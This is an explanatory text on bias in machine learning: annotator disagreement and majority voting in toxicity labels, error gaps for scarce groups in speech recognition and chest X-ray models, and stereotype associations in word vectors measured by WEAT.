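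The classifier trained on the first set was also 1.5 times as likely to label a tweet offensive when its author was African American. This test used 5.4 million other tweets, by people who had stated their race in a survey, so it didn't depend on guessing dialect from words. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the same kind of bias in classifiers trained on five sets of tweets.

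These results do not prove that the annotators were wrong. Sap and colleagues assume that tweets in one dialect are no more toxic on average than tweets in the other. The collection method could also have produced part of the correlation, since the first set began with a search for 1,000 terms from a database of hate speech.

Their experiment with annotators is more direct. They collected five new ratings for each of 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with different workers in each. One group saw only the tweet. A second group also saw its estimated dialect, and a third was asked to consider the author's likely race. The figures below are for tweets in African American English.

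| What annotators were told | Offensive to anyone | Offensive to the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| The dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The tweets were the same, so the extra information changed the labels. The fall from 26.9% to 23.2% was not statistically significant, but the other three falls were. The wording of the question mattered even more than the extra information, since annotators were much more likely to say that a tweet could offend someone than that it offended them. It is less clear which ratings were right. About three-quarters of the annotators were White, and Sap and colleagues note that some may have given milder ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced.

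### When members of the targeted group do the labelling

A developer can ask members of the group that a post targets to judge it, instead of giving outsiders more information. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) recruited 828 annotators in the United States to rate the toxicity of 6,822 posts about eight groups on a scale from 1 to 5. Three members of the targeted group and three non-members rated each post. A language model had written 2,520 of the posts for an earlier dataset, and the other 4,302 repeat those statements with machine-written comments before and after them.

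Members and non-members disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. In most of these disagreements, non-members saw harm where members saw none. This was true for posts about women, Black people, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people, but for posts about Asian people, non-members more often missed harm that members saw. For posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, the two kinds of disagreement were roughly balanced. So recruiting more members would not simply make a classifier more lenient or more strict.

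Existing tools did poorly on this dataset. Perspective was 58.6% accurate and OpenAI's moderation tool 63.6%, compared with 75.2% for a small Llama model that Suvarna and colleagues trained on members' ratings. But these scores partly depend on their decision to treat members' ratings as correct. A tool that agreed perfectly with non-members would have been marked wrong on every post where the two groups differed. There are good reasons for the decision, since members have more experience of what is said about them and bear more of the harm, but the test can't show that it is right.

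The researchers also trained the same model on other labels, and always tested it against members' ratings. Accuracy was 72.3% after training on non-members' ratings and 74.9% after training on a majority vote of both sides. With 669 posts in the test, the difference between 74.9% and 75.2% is about two posts. Using a majority vote therefore barely lowered accuracy here, but members cast half of the votes, and they would cast a far smaller share in an ordinary pool of annotators.

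### The arithmetic of majority vote

Suppose a developer draws three annotators at random for each post, from a pool in which a share p belongs to the group that the post is about. The group holds the majority when at least two of the three are members, which has the probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³

If a group makes up 13% of the annotator pool, and three annotators drawn at random label each post by majority vote, the group holds the majority on 4.6% of posts. About 66% of posts get no annotator from the group, and another 30% get one, whom the other two can outvote. Adding annotators from the same pool makes this worse. With five per post, the group holds the majority on only 1.8%.

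Voting also exaggerates whatever view is common in the pool. If 70% of non-members and 10% of members would call a phrase offensive, 62% of individual ratings in the same pool would be "offensive", rising to 68% of majority labels from three annotators and 72% from five. If all three annotators were members, about 3% of majority labels would be "offensive".

The usual defence of majority vote is that it removes mistakes. If one annotator in three misreads a post, the other two correct the label. This works when there is a right answer and the errors are independent, so it matters whether annotators who disagree are making mistakes or applying different standards.

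Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied this question in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* using HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts in which three annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on nearly half of the posts. In the test set, 42.6% of the disagreements were only about whether a post was hateful or offensive.

HateXplain's annotators also highlighted the words that justified their label. Muhumuza and colleagues measured the overlap between two annotators' highlights as the number of words both highlighted, divided by the number that either did. The overlap averaged 0.59 for pairs who disagreed between "hateful" and "offensive" and 0.57 for pairs who agreed, a difference small enough to be chance. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words but chose different labels. These results suggest that the disagreement didn't come from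 careless reading, which should have led annotators who chose different labels to highlight different words.

This suggests that many annotators noticed the same thing but applied different thresholds. The evidence is not conclusive, because in a short post with one slur even a hasty reader would highlight the slur. The dataset also doesn't record who the annotators were, so it can't show whether the thresholds differ between social groups or only between individuals.

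Three classifiers that the researchers trained on HateXplain were right on about 80% of the posts where annotators agreed and 55% to 58% of those where they did not. Part of this drop comes from the test, which counts the majority label as correct. When annotators split two to one, an annotator chosen at random from the three would match the majority only two-thirds of the time. More worryingly, the classifier trained on majority labels, which do not record disagreement, was confident when it was wrong. On posts that divided annotators between "hateful" and "offensive", it gave its wrong answers an average probability of 71%.

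### How well demographics predict a rating

Several studies suggest that annotators' thresholds don't mostly follow their race, gender or age, so a developer may not be able to fix the labels by balancing the pool. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), by Orlikowski and colleagues, is named after the mistake of inferring what an individual thinks from the average of a group. The researchers built demographic groups into a model that predicts each annotator's labels, and concluded that the variation between annotators goes well beyond demographics. In a later experiment by Orlikowski's team, training a language model on ratings made it better at predicting them, but giving it the annotators' demographics did not help.

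*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) compared five datasets and found that how well demographics predict annotators' ratings depends on the task. Age strongly predicted how people rated conversations between doctors and patients, and race strongly predicted how they rated politeness. Demographics predicted little in a dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations. The paper's model, designed to learn separate patterns for different groups, did best on a set of 107,620 toxicity rating tasks with more than 17,000 annotators, but had no advantage on the safety data.

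Labels can be biased even if an annotator's group only weakly predicts their individual answers. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another would call a post toxic. Knowing an annotator's group would barely help to guess their answer. But a majority of three annotators from the first group would label the post toxic 57% of the time, compared with 43% for the second group. With 101 annotators, the figures would be about 84% and 16%. Majority voting can turn a small difference in opinion into a large difference in labels because it discards the margin. The studies of individual prediction are still evidence against the idea that one annotator can speak for their whole group.

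### Training on all of the judgements

An alternative is to keep every judgement. If three annotators call a comment "moderate" and two call it "severe", a model can learn the 60/40 split instead of the single label "moderate". In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is worthwhile, using 9,553 Instagram comments that annotators had judged to be cyberbullying, each with five ratings of severity. All five annotators agreed on only 4.1% of the comments, even though they had a rubric with examples. This result gives some reason to doubt that graded scales of harm, which Muhumuza and colleagues recommend for reducing disagreement, are enough.

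The cheap competitor to retraining is calibration, which adjusts the probabilities of a finished model. The simplest version, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores z by a number T before turning them into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

With raw scores of 3, 1 and 0 for three levels of severity, a model gives probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. Setting T to 2 changes them to 63%, 23% and 14%, which keeps their order but brings them closer together.

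Bisharat and colleagues used the Brier score, which is based on squared differences, to measure how far each model's probabilities were from the annotators' actual split. A lower score is better, but even a perfect model would score about 0.069 because five ratings are only a small sample of opinion.

| Model | Brier score | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.294 | 0% |
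| The same, with temperature scaling | 0.182 | 50% |
| The same, adjusted to the annotators' splits | 0.144 | 67% |
| Trained on the splits, then adjusted | 0.137 | 70% |

Training on the full splits was better, and remained better when the researchers repeated the training, but nearly all of the improvement was possible without using the splits. Results were similar on two other datasets, one on irony and one on abuse of chatbots. Temperature scaling closed 63% of the gap on the irony data and 27% on the abuse data, while training on the splits closed 67% and 32%.

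With either method, a model can match one group's judgements better than another's. In the irony data, which records annotators' gender, men's and women's majority verdicts differed on 26% of the items. The model trained on majority labels matched men's ratings better than women's (0.283 against 0.318, where lower is closer). Training on the splits improved the match for both, to 0.205 and 0.244, but the gap between men and women was no smaller than with a calibrated majority model. A model that makes one prediction per item can't match two groups that disagree. Irony is a fairly harmless subject, so it is uncertain how far this result carries over to abuse.

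Other designs predict each group's judgement separately. In *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026) train a model that accounts for both the annotator's group and the group that a post is about. The model learns one component for each of eight annotator groups and eight target groups, and adds the relevant two together. This takes 16 components, whereas a separate one for every pairing would take 64, many with hardly any data. The developer then decides how to weight the groups' predicted judgements, and could for instance give women's more weight for posts about women. The method improved predictions for individual groups on two toxicity datasets.

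Somebody has to choose those weights, which critics may see as a way to pick the answer. But majority vote also has weights, set by the make-up of the pool, and often nobody has decided what that make-up should be. The same problem arises when annotators compare a chatbot's answers.

### Language models as annotators

Developers increasingly give annotation work to language models, which are cheaper and faster than people but have their own biases. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and had three native speakers of the relevant dialect label each one for sexism. They then compared GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose model given only instructions, with smaller models they had trained on the human labels.

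GPT-5.6 Terra and the smaller models had fairly close overall scores, but they made opposite mistakes. GPT-5.6 Terra labelled too much text as sexist, including religious advice on modesty and neutral debate about gender roles. The smaller models missed sexism that was implicit or expressed as rules for how women should behave. Giving GPT-5.6 Terra the annotators' own definition of sexism reduced its false flags but didn't eliminate them. If a developer used its answers as training labels, the next classifier would probably learn to treat ordinary religious talk as sexist. Testing that classifier on other labels from GPT-5.6 Terra would not reveal the problem.

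Other comparisons also found that models are imperfect substitutes for human annotators. Bisharat and colleagues gave two language models the same rubric as their annotators, and both matched the majority label less well than the best models trained on human ratings. In Suvarna and colleagues' tests, three general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google agreed with members of the targeted group on 68% to 70% of posts. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

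Using several copies of one model as annotators doesn't solve the problem, because they tend to make the same mistakes, whereas people's idiosyncrasies partly cancel out in a vote. Some researchers therefore ask a model to answer as a person of a given age, race or gender. Xu and colleagues tried this where a group had few annotators, and the answers matched human ratings moderately well. But the model may give a stereotype of the group's opinion, which would then count as the group's own opinion in the data.

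Models can also shape a dataset without labelling anything. Bazaid and Zubiaga used a small Llama model to search 77,603 comments for likely sexism, because a random sample would have contained very little. The model flagged 16.8% of the comments, and the researchers oversampled these so that they made up 41.9% of the comments sent to annotators. They also included many unflagged comments so that the dataset would not be limited to the kinds of sexism the model could already detect.

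## Why do models do worse on groups that are scarce in the data?

A model can be less accurate for one group even when every label is correct. Training usually minimizes the average error over all examples, and a group with few examples has little effect on that average.

The table below compares two invented models on a dataset in which 95% of the examples come from group A and 5% from group B.

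| | Errors in group A | Errors in group B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 5% | 40% | 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 40% = 6.75% |
| Model 2 | 8% | 10% | 0.95 × 8% + 0.05 × 10% = 8.1% |

A developer who minimises average error ends up with Model 1, although it makes four times as many errors on group B as Model 2. In general, the quantity to minimise is

L(f) = Σ p(g) × L(f, g)

where L(f, g) is the average error of model f on group g, p(g) is the group's share of the examples, and the sum runs over all groups. These shares describe the dataset, which may not resemble the people the model will serve. With the same two models, Model 2 would have the lower average if group B supplied more than one example in eleven, or about 9%.

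The example assumes that no available model does well on both groups. A more flexible model that got 5% of group A and 10% of group B wrong would have the lowest average error of the three, and nobody would have to choose between the groups. But even a flexible model may not be able to learn the pattern in group B from only a few examples.

### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) separate these causes in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* by splitting each group's error into three parts. Noise is the error that even the best possible rule would make with the recorded features. If two loan applicants have identical records and only one defaults, no rule can predict both outcomes correctly. Bias, in its statistical sense, is the error that arises because the typical model a training method produces differs from the best possible rule, for instance because it fits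 a straight line to a curved pattern. Variance is the error that comes from training on one particular sample, since another sample would have produced a somewhat different model.

The gap between groups 0 and 1 is then

gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

where N, B and V are each group's noise, bias and variance.

| Part | Why it may be larger for one group | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
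| Variance | The group has fewer examples, or more varied ones | More examples from the group |
| Bias | One rigid rule fits the other group better | A more flexible model |
| Noise | The recorded features predict the group's outcomes less well | New features |

More data of the same kind therefore mainly cures variance. Chen and colleagues describe a group's error as a curve that falls with its number of examples n towards a floor δ:

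error = αn^(−β) + δ

If α = 1, β = 0.5 and both groups have an error floor of 5%, then 9,500 examples from group A and 500 from group B give errors of about 6.0% and 9.5%. Ten times as much data from each group lowers the errors to 5.3% and 6.4%, so the gap shrinks from 3.4 points to 1.1. But if group B's floor were 10%, the gap would never fall below 5 points.

Chen and colleagues found both patterns in real data. They predicted whether people in a US census dataset earned more than $50,000 a year. When they increased the training set from 1,000 people to 10,000, the gap between men and women in false negatives (high earners whom the model classed as low earners) fell by 40%. Their fitted curves suggested that even with unlimited data, gaps of about 4 percentage points in false negatives and 8 points in false positives would remain. Among managers and executives, the model classed 41% of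 high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men as low earners. More detailed job categories might reduce that difference. In a test on book reviews, the curves suggested that sampling more books by the less represented gender could remove the gap completely.

The smallest group does not always have the highest error rate. Chen and colleagues also predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. Hispanic patients made up only 3.4% of the data but had the lowest error rate, below that of White patients, who made up 70.8%. A group's error rate depends on how hard its outcomes are to predict as well as on its size.

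In practice, it can be difficult to separate bias, variance and noise. A developer can estimate variance by training repeatedly on different samples, but *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that bias and noise are defined relative to the best possible rule, which is usually unknown. Chen and colleagues' method also assumes that the labels are correct. If they are wrong for one group, as in the hospital cost algorithm, the curve falls as the model gets better at predicting the wrong labels.

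### Speech recognition for Black and White speakers

The best-known case of a gap that probably comes from scarce data is speech recognition. For *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 White speakers. They matched 2,141 audio clips from each group by the speaker's age and gender and the clip's length, for a total of 19.8 hours. They then compared each machine transcript with a human one, using the word error rate:

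word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of words the system substituted, left out and inserted, and N is the number of words in the human transcript.

The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. Even the most accurate system, Microsoft's, had rates of 27% and 15%. The systems got more than half the words wrong in 23% of the clips of Black speakers and 1.6% of those of White speakers.

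Koenecke and colleagues' evidence suggests that the gap comes from pronunciation and rhythm. When they compared 206 short phrases that Black and White speakers had said in the same words, the error rates were still about twice as high for Black speakers. Missing words could not explain the gap, because the systems' vocabularies included at least 98% of the words that each group spoke. Grammar apparently could not explain it either, because three public language models predicted Black speakers' word sequences better than White speakers' on average, although they did worse on some constructions of African American English, such as "he a pastor".

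They concluded that the systems had probably learned from too little audio of Black speakers, but they inferred this without having the companies' training data. Region could also have affected the comparison, because the Black speakers lived in the eastern United States and the White speakers in California. *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English* (2024) warns that differences in sound quality and transcription practice can add to such gaps. It draws on the same collection of interviews with Black speakers but compares it with a different set of recordings. However, Koenecke and colleagues found more errors where speakers used more features of African American English. In Rochester, New York, where Black speakers used few of these features, the median error rate was 20%, close to the 15% and 18% at the Californian sites.

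Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, removed the regional difference by using only speakers from the Pacific Northwest. All of them read words in the same sentence, "write ___ today". The four commercial systems the researchers tested in 2022 had average error rates of 15% for White speakers, 20% for Black speakers, 21% for members of the Yakama people and 23% for Mexican American speakers. These figures are rough because each group had only four speakers.

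The most recent comparison, *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026), tested nine openly available speech recognition models on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same set of sentences. Of seven ethnic groups, Black speakers were transcribed with the highest error rate by all nine models, and the gap from White speakers was clear in every model except OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3.

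| Test | Black speakers | White speakers | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koenecke and colleagues, average of five systems | 35% | 19% | 16 points | 1.8 |
| Scott and colleagues, average of four systems | 20% | 15% | 5 points | 1.3 |
| Ginjala and colleagues, most accurate model | 8.5% | 2.8% | 5.7 points | 3.0 |
| Ginjala and colleagues, Whisper-large-v3 | 10.3% | 9.4% | 0.8 points | 1.1 |

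The gap has not closed, and whether it has narrowed depends on the measure. The best model in 2026 makes far fewer errors for everyone, but it makes three times as many for Black speakers as for White speakers. The rows don't form a trend, because sentences read aloud are much easier to transcribe than interviews. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) found that five open systems still got between 28.5% and 56.4% of words wrong on interviews in African American English. The most accurate was also the smallest, a tiny version of Whisper trained on much larger and more diverse data. This is further evidence that the training data matter, although these five are not the strongest systems now available.

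### Missed disease on chest X-rays

Scarcity explains less of the gap in chest X-rays. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained neural networks on three public US datasets with 707,626 images in total and measured how often a model reported "no finding" for a patient who had one. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to see first would put the patients it missed at the back of the queue.

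In the largest dataset, the models missed disease more often in women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and patients on Medicaid, public insurance for people with low incomes. The miss rate was often higher still for people who belonged to two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. But in a dataset from a research hospital that selects its patients, the models did worst on men and people over 80, possibly because the test included very few of the oldest patients.

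Images of women made up 48% of the largest dataset, so women's higher rate of missed disease can hardly come from a shortage of examples. Groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms. If the models had learned too little about these groups, both kinds of error should have been more common. The models seem to have classified these patients as healthy too readily. The labels may be partly responsible, since software extracted them from radiologists' reports, and doctors underdiagnose some of the same groups.

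A much larger test supports this reading for race. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which a model can do worse on a group. It may rank the group's images less accurately, so that sick patients don't reliably get higher scores than healthy ones. Or it may rank them equally well but give the whole group higher or lower scores. A hospital normally uses one threshold for everyone, so if every score in a group rises by 0.1, more of the group's patients cross it, both healthy and sick.

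Lotfinia and colleagues tested 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals. To measure ranking, they calculated the chance that a random image with a disease gets a higher score than a random image without it. This chance did not differ significantly between racial groups for any model at either hospital. The rate of false alarms did differ, in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other, with median differences of 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 images without the disease. Pretraining the image-processing part of the models on racially balanced data did not change the result.

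So a shortage of images does not seem to be the main cause of these racial gaps. Smaller differences in ranking may have gone undetected because some groups were small. The second hospital's test set, for example, had only 515 Black patients.

Neither of two recent tests suggests that better models have removed the problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) reported that the rate of missed disease differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Part of such a gap may arise because older and younger people have different diseases, some of which are easier to see on an X-ray. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) therefore tests every group on the same mix of findings.

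### Selection and capture bias

A group can have plenty of images and still be badly represented if the images are unusual in some way. In 2011, the computer vision researchers Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros showed that a program could tell which dataset a photograph came from, even when the datasets were supposed to show the same kinds of object. *Learning in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* summarises the three causes they identified.

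Selection bias comes from how people find images. A web search for "doctor" returns pictures that people chose to publish online, which may show few older women. Capture bias comes from how photographers take the pictures. If nearly all pictures of mugs show the handle on the right, a model may fail on a mug that faces the other way. Negative set bias comes from the images used as examples of what an object is not. A model trained only to distinguish cars from animals may classify a boat as a car.

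These faults become social bias when they affect groups differently. For example, chest X-rays come in two main views, and hospitals often use the front-to-back view for patients too ill to stand. If one racial group has more front-to-back images, a difference between views will look like a difference between races. Lotfinia and colleagues cite work by Lotter, who reduced a racial gap in missed disease by choosing a separate threshold for each view.

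Torralba and Efros recommend training on one dataset and testing on another, since a model that has learned the quirks of one dataset will do worse on others. They also suggest collecting from several sources, adding negative examples from other datasets, and flipping or cropping images. Flipping helps when most mugs in a dataset have their handles on the same side, but it can't add images of a group of people missing from the data.

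### Is bias only a data problem?

All of these faults lie in the data, which fits the view of Yann LeCun and others that learning algorithms are neutral. Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"*, calls the impartial model a myth. Hooker argues that developers can't rely on fixing the data, because real data are messy and nobody can anticipate every attribute that will matter. They should also examine design choices, which may be easier to change. Researchers can test this argument by changing a model's design, keeping the data the same, and measuring whether the gap between groups changes.

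Bias amplification, in which a model exaggerates an imbalance in its training data, is one piece of evidence. In 2017, Jieyu Zhao and colleagues trained a model to describe photographs of people doing things. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training images of cooking, but the model identified a man as the cook in only 16% of the test images. A model can produce this effect just by minimising its errors. If the cook's gender is unclear in some pictures and two-thirds of cooks are women, the model makes the fewest errors by always guessing "woman", so it labels 100% of the cooks in those pictures as women when only about 67% are.

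Melissa Hall and colleagues studied the effect in 2022 using artificial biases whose strength they could set exactly. Amplification varied with the model's size, accuracy and overconfidence, the amount of training data, and the length of training. It occurred mainly when the model could recognise the group more easily than what it was supposed to classify. In the cooking example, this would mean recognising a woman more easily than what she was doing.

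Compression provides more direct evidence, because it starts from a finished model. To fit a neural network on a phone, developers delete many of its connections (pruning) or store its numbers less precisely (quantization). *Smaller Models, Bigger Biases* describes experiments in which a Google team under Hooker and Nyalleng Moorosi compressed image-recognition models. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but errors rose sharply on a small set of examples, often ones with features that were rare in the training data.

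Privacy-preserving training can have a similar effect. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can influence a model, so that nobody can work out from the model whether that record was in the data. In the usual method, each example i proposes a change gᵢ to the model. The developer shortens any proposal longer than a limit C and adds random noise:

change = average of [gᵢ × min(1, C / |gᵢ|)] + noise

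Differentially private training limits the length of each example's gradient, which is the change that example would make to the model, and then adds noise. Examples that the model gets badly wrong tend to have the longest gradients, and a scarce group often has a higher proportion of them. If 95 examples from group A have gradients of length 0.8 and five from group B have gradients of length 4, group B contributes 21% of the total length. Limiting each gradient to length 1 reduces that share to 6%, and the noise then obscures what is left. In 2019, Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a gender classifier was less accurate on darker faces than on lighter ones, and that differentially private training widened the gap.

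The gap in performance between groups depends on both the data and the training method. Two developers with the same data can produce different gaps by making different choices, so the method is not neutral. Defenders of neutrality can argue that these methods only expose an imbalance already in the data, which is a reasonable point about where the gap starts. Pruning would not hurt a rare group if no group were rare, and the cooking model would have no majority to guess if half of the cooks were men.

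Balancing the data also helps less than the reply implies. Tianlu Wang and colleagues reported in 2019 that models amplified links between gender and objects or activities even after the researchers balanced every label between men and women. Images contain many unlabelled details that can still differ by gender. If those differences also count as imbalance in the data, the claim that bias comes from the data becomes almost impossible to test.

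Models also don't always copy the bias in their data. If a prejudiced employer hires only the most impressive Black applicants, a model trained on its employees' performance ratings may overestimate other Black applicants, much as selective loan officers can make a bank's model underestimate risk. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) shows that such a model can recommend more Black applicants than it would have if the employer had been fair. This result depends on the prejudice affecting who enters the data. If the prejudice also affects the ratings, the model may learn it instead.

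The strong form of the neutrality thesis is therefore false, and Stinson is right that bias enters through algorithm design and model building as well as data collection. But most of these experiments involve groups or features that were already rare or unevenly distributed, so they don't show that design choices usually matter more than the data.

### Remedies and their costs

The most obvious remedy is to collect more examples from the scarce group. This can reduce the gap without making the model worse for anyone else, but it is slow. Heldreth (2023), in *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices*, announced a project by Google and the university to record African American English. In 2025, Howard University reported the release of more than 600 hours of speech, which researchers had travelled across the United States to collect. Whisper's first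 versions learned from 680,000 hours. In a collection of that size, the new recordings would make up less than 0.1% of the data and barely affect the average error, so a developer would have to give them extra weight or train on them separately.

Collecting more data can also harm the people it is supposed to help. After criticism of face analysis systems that did worst on darker-skinned women, companies looked for more varied photographs. According to Prospect's *How to make better algorithms*, Google allegedly sent contractors to photograph dark-skinned homeless people in exchange for $5 gift cards. A cheaper option is to search existing recordings. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) describes a classifier that learns to detect the dialect from a small set of examples and picks out more speech for training.

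A developer can also keep the data and change the objective. Reweighting makes each example from a scarce group count for more. In the case of groups A and B, giving the groups equal influence means counting each example from group B 19 times as heavily. The average error rates become 22.5% for Model 1 and 9% for Model 2, so Model 2 does better on the new objective. Among 10,000 people with the same mix of groups, it would make 150 fewer errors on group B than Model 1 and 285 more on group A. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much equality between the groups matters. Reweighting also magnifies any mistakes or oddities in the scarce group's few examples, so it can increase variance.

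Another objective is to minimise the error of whichever group is worst off:

choose f to minimise the largest L(f, g) over all groups g

This also selects Model 2, whose worst error is 10% instead of 40%. But large neural networks can often fit all of their training examples perfectly, including those from scarce groups. The training error is then zero for every group, so neither new weights nor a focus on the worst-off group changes much. The gap appears only on new examples. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated this problem in 2019 and found that the method worked when they also kept the networks from fitting the training data so closely. Accuracy for the worst-off group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points in their tests, while average accuracy stayed high.

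The method has two other drawbacks. If a group's error is high because of noise, training will keep concentrating on errors that it can't reduce, possibly making the model less accurate for everyone else. The developer also needs to know which group each training example belongs to. Lotfinia and colleagues used six chest X-ray datasets, and only two of them record race. Training a separate model for each group requires the same information, and when Chen and colleagues tried it, errors increased for both groups because each model had fewer examples to learn from.

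If a model ranks patients equally well in every group, as the chest X-ray models apparently did for race, a hospital can set a different threshold for each group without retraining. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warn that the number of thresholds grows quickly. Four racial groups, two sexes, four age bands and three types of insurance make 96 combinations. The 552 Hispanic patients in Lotfinia and colleagues' test data would be spread over 24 of these, and an average of 23 patients in each is too few to set a reliable threshold.

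Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) also object in principle, arguing in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that forcing error rates to be equal can mean treating people with the same risk differently. This objection is strong if the scores are calibrated within each group, as in the earlier lending example. But if the same score corresponds to a 20% risk in one group and 40% in another, a shared threshold treats patients with the same risk differently, and separate thresholds can correct that. A hospital should therefore check calibration before it changes the thresholds.

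## How does learning without labels pick up stereotypes?

A model trained on raw text can learn to associate nurses with women because it learns which words occur together. This can happen even though the training uses no labels that an annotator could get wrong and no proxy chosen by a developer.

Suppose a model has to fill in a hidden pronoun in sentences about nurses, and the pronoun is "she" in 80% of them and "he" in the rest. Training usually minimises the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the hidden word. This average is 1 bit if the model gives each pronoun 50%, and it reaches its minimum of 0.72 bits if the model gives "she" 80% and "he" 20%. Training therefore pushes the model towards the proportions in the text.

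### Pointwise mutual information

Raw counts are a poor measure of association, because two common words will often occur together by chance. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words x and y occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))]

Take an invented corpus of a million short windows of text, in which "nurse" occurs in 1,000 windows.

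| | Windows with the pronoun | Expected with "nurse" by chance | Actual number with "nurse" | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "she" | 20,000 | 20 | 80 | log₂ 4 = +2 bits |
| "he" | 40,000 | 40 | 20 | log₂ 0.5 = −1 bit |

The scores differ by three bits, and each bit is a factor of two, so "nurse" is associated eight times as strongly with "she" as with "he". The raw counts differ only by a factor of four, because "he" is twice as common as "she" in the corpus as a whole.

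Language models seem to reproduce stereotypes found in their training text. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used pairs of sentences that differ in one term, such as a claim that Italy is full of "lazy" or "diligent" people. They measured how strongly the training corpus linked each group to each term. Two small open models were more likely to prefer the stereotyped sentence when the stereotype was stronger in the corpus. This correlation was absent before training and appeared early in pretraining. The researchers controlled for word frequency and sentence length, but they did not alter the corpus to see whether the preferences changed, so the study does not establish that the corpus caused them.

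### From counts to word vectors

A word vector is an embedding of a single word, often about 300 numbers long. One way to make them is to build a table of the PMI between every pair of words and compress each word's row. In 2014, Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed that word2vec, a popular method that learns by predicting neighbouring words, implicitly does something very similar.

Words with similar neighbours get similar vectors, even if they never occur together. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

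Using all of a word's neighbours helps because people often don't state the obvious. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse". Counting only these phrases would suggest that most nurses are men, but word vectors place "nurse" closer to "female" than to "male" because they also reflect the other words around "nurse".

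### The Word Embedding Association Test

The Implicit Association Test measures people's associations by timing them as they sort words. Most people are faster when they press one key for flowers and pleasant words and another for insects and unpleasant words than when the pairings are reversed. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) adapts the test to word vectors, using the cosine similarity between vectors in place of reaction times.

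The test compares two lists of target words, X and Y, such as male and female names, using two lists of attribute words, A and B, such as career and family words. The association of one target word w is

s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

If "John" has an average cosine of 0.30 with the career words and 0.20 with the family words, its score is +0.10. The effect size is then

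d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

Caliskan and colleagues took word lists from the original psychological studies and applied the test to vectors that another team had built from 840 billion tokens of web text.

| Association | d for people | d for word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
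| European American names with pleasant words, African American names with unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics with male words, arts with female | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Young people's names with pleasant words, old people's with unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

They found every stereotype they tested for. They also tested names from an experiment in which employers were 50% more likely to interview applicants with European American names than applicants with identical résumés and African American names. The vectors for the European American names were closer to those for pleasant words.

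The two columns in the table are not comparable, because one reflects variation between people and the other variation between words. Even by itself, *d* is a poor measure of how large a bias is, because it measures how cleanly the two lists separate rather than how far apart they are. If eight male names all scored 0.02 and eight female names all scored 0.01, *d* would be 2, the highest possible value, despite the tiny difference. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test systematically overestimates bias.

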